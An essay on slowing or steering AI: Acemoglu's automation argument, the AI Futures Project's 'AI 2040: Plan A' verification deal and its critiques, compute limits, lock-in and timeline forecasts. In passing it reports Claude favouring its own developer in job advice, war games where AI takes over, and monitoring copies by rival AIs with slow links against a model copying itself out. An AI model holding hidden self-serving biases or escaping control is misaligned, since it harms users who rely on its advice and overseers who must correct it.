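Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, thinks companies are building the wrong kind of AI. In a 2019 paper with Pascual Restrepo, he explains that technology takes over some of workers' tasks but also creates new tasks that people do better than machines. New tasks have mattered a great deal. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the two effects roughly balanced for four decades after the Second World War, but that automation has outpaced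 the creation of new tasks since the late 1980s.

Some automation replaces workers without making anyone much more productive. A self-checkout till, for example, mostly moves the cashier's work to the customer. Companies still buy such machines, partly because of taxes. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxes labour at 25% to 33% and software and equipment at only about 5%. Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and software can do it for $110. If taxes add 25% and 5%, the worker costs $125 and the software about $116, so the employer automates the task even though the worker was cheaper before tax. Acemoglu would tax labour, software and equipment more equally, give workers more say over new technology, and spend public money on AI that helps people such as nurses and electricians do more skilled work.

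Acemoglu's case for steering AI toward helping workers is strongest while people still do many tasks better than AI. He expected this to last, and in 2024 he estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Models have improved enormously since then. If AI could do every task more cheaply than people, including new ones, taxing labor and capital equally would not bring the jobs back. Society may therefore have only a limited time to choose between helping and replacing workers, and delaying more capable AI would extend that time.

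### Who gains power from it

Someone who expects AI to replace most workers on schedule can still care who owns it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, fears that one to three companies could take over most work while choosing their AIs' values in private. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he mentions an experiment in which Claude compared two job offers and recommended the better-paid one more often when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The bias was small, but a similar political bias could affect an election if millions of voters relied on the same model.

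Publishing how companies train their models would make it harder to hide biases in them, and letting rivals catch up would leave no single company in charge. But more competitors can also make a race more dangerous, as they do in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. A plan to spread power therefore has to keep the extra competitors from racing.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project tried to steer all four things at once in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story with more than a dozen technical supplements, published in July 2026. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the story "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%.

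The story's predictions are conditional. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors recommend a few central measures and then try to predict what would happen if governments adopted them. For instance, governments in the story give foreigners a smaller share of AI's profits than Americans. The authors think this would happen, though they would prefer equal shares in the long run. Many readers found it hard to tell the hopes from the predictions, and Kokotajlo accepts that the authors could have been clearer.

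The main aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion, which is recursive self-improvement so fast that AI might go from human level to superintelligence within a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the story's text, explains how two governments that don't trust each other could check that neither was starting one:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
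2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The authors think they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move those chips to data centres that the other side can inspect.

Companies would have to publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, including their methods, but not the finished models. Data centres that serve customers would keep customers' conversations private, and special equipment would prevent anyone from using these centres for large training runs. Each country would still regulate its own companies, while everyone else could see what those companies were doing.

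In the story, the governments sign the deal in 2029 and stop all new training for about six months while engineers install the monitoring equipment. In the early 2030s they allow more capable AI step by step, raising the same limit in both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as good as the best human experts, and set vast numbers of copies to work on the alignment problem. In case the copies are untrustworthy, AIs from other companies watch them, and the data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Around 2040, once researchers are confident they have solved the problem, governments give AI the final say over a few dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

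The inspections look feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. In an emergency, inspectors could check by hand that the chips were cold and switched off, though nobody could use the chips in the meantime.

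The slowdown would apply to research, but life would still change extremely fast. By 2032 or 2033 the economy in the story grows by about 85% a year, and governments later agree to cap growth at 100% a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Kokotajlo expects people to be much richer but bewildered, with new ideologies and political parties replacing many of today's. These figures are among the least certain parts of the story. Mowshowitz thinks they are too optimistic, but that the plan would still make sense with much slower growth.

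Readers have little reason to accept any of this unless they expect superintelligence soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the story so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin. The technologist Ramez Naam objects that the controls on chips and research would lead to authoritarianism, and he considers the threat used to justify them made up. Mowshowitz replies that restricting chips is nothing like running a dictatorship, but agrees that adopting such a plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence is decades away.

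### Whether the deal would hold

Even two willing governments may be unable to agree on terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can't settle which country keeps the lead. Plan A would give China access to American research methods, which would help persuade Beijing but might make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would have the opposite problem. Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can trade one concession for another, and in the story the United States keeps more computing power than China. He also points out that governments change their minds in a crisis. The United States, for example, allied with the Soviet Union only after Hitler invaded it.

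Publishing all research would be another large concession. A METR researcher writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that it would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Kokotajlo suspects that companies could fool a few auditors, whereas rivals and foreign governments reading the same records would have a strong incentive to find problems.

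A signed deal could still collapse. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The risk of collapse is one reason the authors don't recommend waiting fifty years. They also worry that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach superintelligence after a decade or so, and that cheaper chips and better methods will eventually let small groups train dangerous AI.

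Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worries that a deal that collapsed could leave the world worse off than no deal. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the plan slows improvements in software while companies keep building data centres. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 625 times as fast and take 14 hours.

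The last figure is probably too extreme. A comment on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that researchers have to wait for the results of some experiments however many chips they have. If such waiting made up just 5% of the year's work, the explosion would take at least 18 days. Governments would still have very little time to react, so Davidson's worry still applies.

The proposal already includes a response to this problem, called "mutually assured compute destruction". New American data centres might be built in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's home territory. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them codes. If the deal failed, both sides would lose the chips they had built since signing it and return roughly to where they were in 2029.

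Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation prevents nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If the United States started an intelligence explosion, China could destroy America's chips, but it would know that America would then destroy China's. The losses would also be enormous, because both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, or the cheat could quickly rebuild.

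Kokotajlo replies that the punishment should be painful to impose, so that nobody uses it over a tariff. Governments would use it only against something that frightened them even more than using it would. If they were not that frightened, he argues, the danger would probably be lower than the one we face now. This assumes that governments can judge the danger correctly and quickly. Yet Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe to be safe.

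Davidson would start the other way round, by banning new data centres and chip factories while allowing software to improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could allow more chips later, but persuading them to destroy chips that half the economy depended on would be very hard. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. His main reservation is that an algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed once someone has invented it. Extra chips would also let companies use safer designs that need more computing, such as models that write out their reasoning in plain language. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he is broadly sympathetic to Plan A. He also worries that if the deal failed after China had caught up, China would be much better placed to win a race.

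The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the United States and China wanted a deal like Plan A from the start, and those games went much better on average. But in roughly two, the players limited computing power without making research public. They made little progress on safety, a new American government lifted the limits, and AI took over. The games are useful for finding weaknesses in a plan, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is to work, because a player or organiser decides whether the AIs are dangerous.

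Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the first step. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. American negotiators would be more convincing if their country had already accepted some of the burdens, and Americans would be safer in the meantime if AI advanced faster than expected.

### How much a limit on computing power would slow progress

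Plan A relies on the fact that advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers will discover a method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that under Plan A they might publish it for everyone to use. He would restrict the spread of new ideas as well as chips. Others replied that Plan A does include limits on new methods, and that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing. If the efficient method were kept secret, both governments would still know about it and could secretly use it.

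Kokotajlo argues that the possibility of a small secret project should make us more worried about the present race than about Plan A. If 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do it in a few months with the chips they already have. That seems right, but a secret project would still be just as hard to find.

There is some evidence that small laboratories benefit less from new methods. MIT researchers found that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, and about 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. But this past pattern can't rule out a future method that works well on a few chips.

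On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and some of these were among the most capable in the world. Limiting the size of training runs might therefore do little to slow progress.

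Limits based on how well a model predicts text, the measure OpenAI proposed, have a similar weakness, because prediction depends mostly on pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's statement, gives his counterexamples, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 predicted text better, but scored 137 on an index of overall ability while o3 scored 149. A limit based on prediction would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Developers had improved o3 mainly through training after pretraining, in which a model practises tasks such as coding.

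But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Limiting all of a company's chips could therefore slow progress much more than limiting its largest training run. Suppose the hardware used for training grows fourfold each year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods make hardware six times as effective each year. Together, these would multiply effective computing power by 24 a year. If governments froze the hardware and methods kept improving at the same pace, what had been a year's progress would take about 1.8 years. If the shortage of chips for experiments also halved the pace at which methods improve, it would take about 3.5 years.

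American controls on chip exports are the nearest thing to a real test of what a choice could change, and Chinese companies have far less to spend on computing. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about nine times as much per company per year. Part of the gap comes from a lack of capital, so the controls don't explain all of it.

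Chinese laboratories have also used American chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a company may exaggerate the harm from rules it wants relaxed. If the estimate is right, losing most of its best chips would roughly halve Moonshot's pace of major releases, but would not necessarily slow the world's most capable AI, which American companies build.

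Export controls may also make a later deal harder to reach. Kokotajlo points out that they encourage smuggling, so even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. Even if it were willing to stop, it might then be unable to prove that it had. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

His preferred first step at home is to limit how companies use their chips. He thinks they spend about half of their computing budget on research and training, and he would like to cut this to 20% and leave the rest for customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. A commenter who had worked on Plan A made the much bolder guess that heavy restrictions on the chip supply could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Nobody has tested anything like either policy, so governments would have to monitor what AI could do and adjust the limits as they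 went.

### How long an effect lasts

A tax on software or a ten-year slowdown could matter a great deal to people alive today without affecting anyone in the year 3000. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill assesses an action's long-run effects by three features of the state of affairs it brings about. Significance is how much better or worse that state makes the world while it lasts, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far the state depended on the action, since it might have come about later anyway.

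We can multiply significance, persistence and contingency together. Suppose a law makes the world better by 5 units a year and lasts 200 years, but another government would have passed it 50 years later. The first government made a difference for only 50 of the 200 years, so contingency is 25%, and that government's contribution is 5 × 200 × 0.25 = 250 units. Charles Martin Hall's method of making aluminium has been significant and has lasted 140 years so far. But Paul Héroult found it in the same year, so Hall's own contribution to the long run was tiny.

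The usual objection to planning for the distant future is that most effects don't last. Laws change, companies fail, and later events outweigh the results of earlier ones. If there is a 1% chance each year that something will undo an effect, it lasts 100 years on average, and its chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. This is probably a fair description of most decisions in history, such as a medieval king's decision not to raise a tax, which affects few people's lives today.

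MacAskill, also at Forethought, argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could make some effects last much longer. Path-dependence means later results depend on earlier events. Lock-in is an extreme case, in which later generations have little chance to change course.

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how an institution run by AGI might lock in its goals. Dictatorships and religions have usually changed because leaders died, their successors wanted something different, or rebels or foreign armies defeated them. An institution run by AGI could avoid the first two problems by storing a detailed record of its goals, or even the minds of its founders. It could keep copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. If its AIs drifted from those goals, it could replace them with fresh copies of the originals. The paper argues that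 such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it also had no outside rival and enough power to defeat any rebellion.

They show that such an institution may be technically possible, but not that anybody will create one. Its founders would first have to align AI well enough that it reliably pursued their goals, and then defeat their rivals or reach a binding agreement with them. A world with many competing powers might keep changing, as it always has. Even so, AI could let somebody remove the usual causes of change, which is a good reason not to assume that every effect will fade.

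People with good intentions can also cause lock-in. In Plan A, people give AI lasting control over nuclear weapons so that no future leader can misuse them. Later generations will be safer if that decision is sound, but may be unable to correct it if it is a mistake.

### A ten-year delay against a one-point change

Suppose humanity has a future of one million years, which ends on a fixed date. AI will bring about either a good outcome or a bad one, and either would last for the rest of that time. Delaying a good outcome by ten years removes ten good years. Raising the chance of the good outcome by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 good years on average. By this measure, the change in probability matters 1,000 times as much as the delay.

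Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), assuming a future of billions of years. He concluded that reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The result depends most on how long the outcome lasts. If it lasted 1,000 years on average, one percentage point would be worth ten years, the same as the delay. If it had a 1% chance of ending each year, it would last 100 years on average, so one percentage point would be worth one year and the delay would matter ten times as much. Someone who thinks that nearly all effects fade within a few centuries should therefore care much more about dates.

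The sum also gives a year in the distant future the same weight as a year now. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if AI could soon prevent many of those deaths, a ten-year delay would be a disaster for people alive today. Someone who feels a special duty to them could reject the 1,000-to-1 ratio without disputing any of the facts. So could someone who refuses to accept definite losses now in exchange for small changes in the probability of something far in the future.

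The example also assumes that the delay doesn't change the probability of a good outcome, but supporters of a slowdown want the delay because they think it will raise that probability. In a million-year future, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the probability by just 0.001 percentage points. But it would be harmful if it lowered the probability by any amount, and critics of Plan A think it might.

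Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in the present race, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. If we put the risk in the present race at 50%, the plan would lower it by 35 percentage points, a gain of 350,000 expected years. Davidson describes a case in which the risk would be only 10% without a deal, and a deal that collapses makes it much higher. If it rose to 15%, the deal would mean 50,000 fewer expected years. The ten-year delay hardly changes either result.

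## What timeline forecasts say and what they assume

Anyone who proposes delaying AI by ten years needs some idea of when it would otherwise arrive. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, where 2030 is the forecast for its arrival if they did nothing. Other forecasters give 2027, 2047, 2050 and 2116 for events that all sound like the arrival of human-level AI. They disagree about the technology, but they also predict different events and make different assumptions about human choice.

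Some forecasts are conditional because the forecasters either assume that nobody decides to slow AI development or consider only what would be technically possible. An all-things-considered forecast includes everything the forecaster thinks could affect the date, including laws, treaties and companies' decisions to wait.

### What AI researchers thought possible in 2023

In October 2023, AI Impacts and its partners surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the largest survey of AI researchers they know of. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, when the answers were two years old.

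The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines working alone can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. The result was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In their smaller 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

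Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A nuclear war would clearly break that condition, but a treaty limiting AI research might not, because a respondent who wanted such a treaty would be unlikely to see it as negative. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a negative disruption, so nobody can tell how many of them excluded the possibility of a deliberate slowdown from their forecasts.

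The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and building a website that takes payments, and its instructions about choice were clearer for these. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. This makes sense for laundry, since a laboratory might be able to build a robot that folds it but decide not to. The answers still include guesses about many earlier choices, though, because what a laboratory could do within a year in 2030 depends on who paid for robotics research in the 2020s.

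A separate group of 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their 50% date was 2116. This is almost 70 years later than the date for every task, which is strange because a machine that can do all tasks can presumably do all jobs. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, though the wording probably had some effect. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption.

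That instruction could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought a disruption was very likely. If they saw an 80% chance of full automation by 2116 in a world without disruption, they would have needed to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that prevented it altogether to lower their estimate to 50%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Probably few of them assumed a risk that high when they answered a question about jobs such as truck driver and surgeon.

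All these dates reflect opinion in 2023, before models could do software tasks that take a person hours. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers may lack skill in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI's trajectory. The researchers' answers are therefore more useful for judging what is feasible than for predicting what governments and companies will do.

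### What a panel expects to happen

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

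The panel's definition of AGI is unusually exact. The system must be commercially available and outperform nine out of ten professionals, as they performed in 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must outperform them on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in those jobs, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The event panelists forecast is more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system exists.

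The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Panelists then estimated when it would happen, assuming it did so before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date is therefore also conditional, but on the event happening this century. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall median is somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" is clearly too strong.

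Unlike the researchers in 2023, the panelists were not told to set disruption aside. A panelist who expected a treaty to delay AGI until the 2060s could give a later year, and one who expected a permanent ban could give a lower chance of AGI before 2100. Human decisions could also keep a system from meeting the definition, because AGI would not be commercially available if a company kept it for its own use or a government blocked its sale. The panelists would also need time to notice the system and agree about it, so the forecast event could come well after somebody had built it.

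These answers already reflect possible slowdowns, but we can't tell how much. One panelist may answer 2050 because they think AGI is very hard to build, and another because they think it is fairly easy but governments will delay it. The two would disagree about whether a treaty is worth having, but an average of their dates would not show that.

They also answered before most of the relevant events of 2026. The employees' statement on pacing, the companies' pauses and METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic all came later.

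The same panelists rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, the "technology of the decade", electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

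The experts saw a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two figures are different kinds of average, so the comparison is rough. Still, many of the experts seem to think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. If it does, there would be less time for political decisions than a late AGI date suggests.

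### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project forecasts earlier milestones and gives much earlier dates. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they race, so even this early and alarming forecast leaves an important human decision open. The authors later added that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

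The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the end of 2025, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, partly because the group had become less confident that AI would speed up research before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported this as a delay to a "doom timeline", with superintelligence now expected in 2034.

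The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had seen faster growth in the length of software tasks that models could complete. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one.

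That last change shows a weakness of the method. The model uses effective computing power, which combines the hardware used in training with improvements in methods. The forecast depends on how much of it an Automated Coder would require, which nobody can measure directly. The group first extrapolated from task length, but nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. People also disagree about how much the growth in task length will speed up.

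*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other indicators in August. One is coding speed-up, or how many times faster an AI company's engineers work because of AI. Speed-up is hard to measure, but the authors find it much easier to say what speed-up an Automated Coder would provide. The other is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, on how much computing power companies set aside for customers, and on other factors besides ability. All three authors gave coding speed-up the most weight.

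Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be, because the same person guessed the inputs for each method. The group also acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

These were the authors' forecasts for the Automated Coder in August:

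| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median is only about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but he gave a one in ten chance that the milestone would come after October 2070. Quoting only the medians makes the three forecasts look much more alike than they are.

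The August update also clarifies what the forecasts assume about slowdowns, which matters more for human choice than any of the new dates. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its supporting documents implied that it had allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the forecasters had hardly thought about these, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. From then on, they would forecast only what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

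That decision is defensible, since AI experts have no special knowledge of what Congress or the Chinese government will do. But the group's description of the dates in the table as its "all-things-considered" views can mislead. The group uses the term because it has adjusted the model's output for possible mistakes and for omitted factors, such as shortages of training data. It hasn't adjusted for treaties, laws or voluntary pauses, which an all-things-considered forecast would ordinarily include.

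### Working the formula

The August update includes a much simpler version of the model, which anyone can work through on a calculator. It has three inputs:

- how many times faster AI makes engineers today
- how long the benefit takes to double
- how many times faster engineers would work at the Automated Coder milestone

A speed-up of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the benefit is the speed-up minus 1. The time to the milestone is

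months = doubling time × log2((speed-up at milestone − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1)).

Kokotajlo's inputs were a multiplier of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a multiplier of 20x at the milestone. The benefit, which is the multiplier minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. They would take about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

If governments adopted a policy that halved the pace of progress, each doubling would take 10 months. Reaching the benefit would still require 4.2 doublings, but they would take about 42 months. The milestone would move to February 2030 only because people were developing the technology more slowly.

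Here are the results of changing one input at a time:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Milestone needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Policy makes doubling take 10 months, from now | 42 | February 2030 |
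| Same policy, starting a year later | 30 | February 2029 |

The alternative figures for today's speed-up and the doubling time come from disagreements. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' answers averaged 4x. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Lifland and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.5 months from Anthropic's surveys, after correcting for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

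The policy changes the date about as much as the disagreement over how useful AI is today does, so a wide range of dates doesn't imply that policy has little effect. The range does make the size of the effect hard to predict. In this formula, doubling the doubling time always doubles the wait, so the same policy adds 13 months to the wait if AI already makes engineers four times as fast, and 44 months if it hardly helps them yet.

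Waiting makes the policy less effective. If progress continues unchecked for a year, the benefit doubles 2.4 times, leaving about 1.8 doublings for the policy to slow. The policy then delays the milestone by 9 months instead of 21.

Halving the pace would be ambitious, since it is the most Kokotajlo expects from his proposed limit on companies' research computing. The least he expects is a 25% slowdown, which would make each doubling take about 6.7 months and delay the milestone by only seven months, to December 2028.

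The formula is too simple to guide policy on its own. It assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but in the full model the doubling time shrinks as AI does more of the work of improving AI. This is one reason Kokotajlo's forecast of November 2027 is earlier than the formula's date. The formula also assumes that the policy works from its first day and never lapses. Still, the calculation shows that a date based on a fixed 5-month doubling time is not evidence that a policy would fail.

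### The November update

By 10 November the August forecast dates were outdated. METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7). This is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because more productive staff still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

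The November forecasts concern two later milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. All the forecasters expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they gave the Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

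They reached this view by several methods. Extrapolating from how much faster employees say they work gives a date of mid-2028, while Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated point to late 2027. The earliest median, February 2027, comes from running the AI Futures Model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by as much as METR's estimates imply. Few runs met that condition, so this date depends on atypical results from a model that had just made a large error. The date is later if the forecasters also require the runs to match their estimate of AI's smaller effect in May.

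The headline says that the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all", with no conditions. The text says that the forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and then calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The forecast and the call for a pause are consistent, because a pause would make the assumption false. But a reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that forecasters had found the date inevitable.

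The evidence behind the new dates is also open to dispute. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. With that figure, the August formula would leave less than one doubling to go, or about four months. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews and covers many kinds of work besides coding. If the employees really were 12 times as productive, it would be surprising that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

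In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google about real tasks, which are messier than benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. His evidence includes little or nothing from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they examined. If Naam is right about the whole industry, the forecast dates should be later even if nobody slows development.

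Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He says all these dates would move later if companies or governments limited progress. He also recommends asking "time until what?", since forecasters may mean the first system with a given ability, its first large effect on the world, or the point after which people can no longer change the outcome.

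According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. This date is a target, so it reflects what OpenAI is trying to do as well as what it thinks is possible. OpenAI could change the target at any time, as it did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The condition in the November forecast may be hard to judge. If several companies copied Anthropic's six-week delay and the AI researcher arrived in early 2028, the forecasters could say that a slowdown had broken their condition, while a critic could say that the delays were too small to count and the forecast had failed. To prevent this dispute, forecasters would have to say in advance how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

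### Comparing the dates

The AI researchers of 2023 and the superforecasters of 2026 answered very different questions, so their shared median year of 2047 does not show that they agree.

| Forecast | Event | Date of 50% chance | Treatment of human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Assumes no "major negative disruption" to science |
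| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | Asks what is feasible, without that assumption |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Includes possible slowdowns |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | Includes possible slowdowns |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Assumes the fastest feasible progress |
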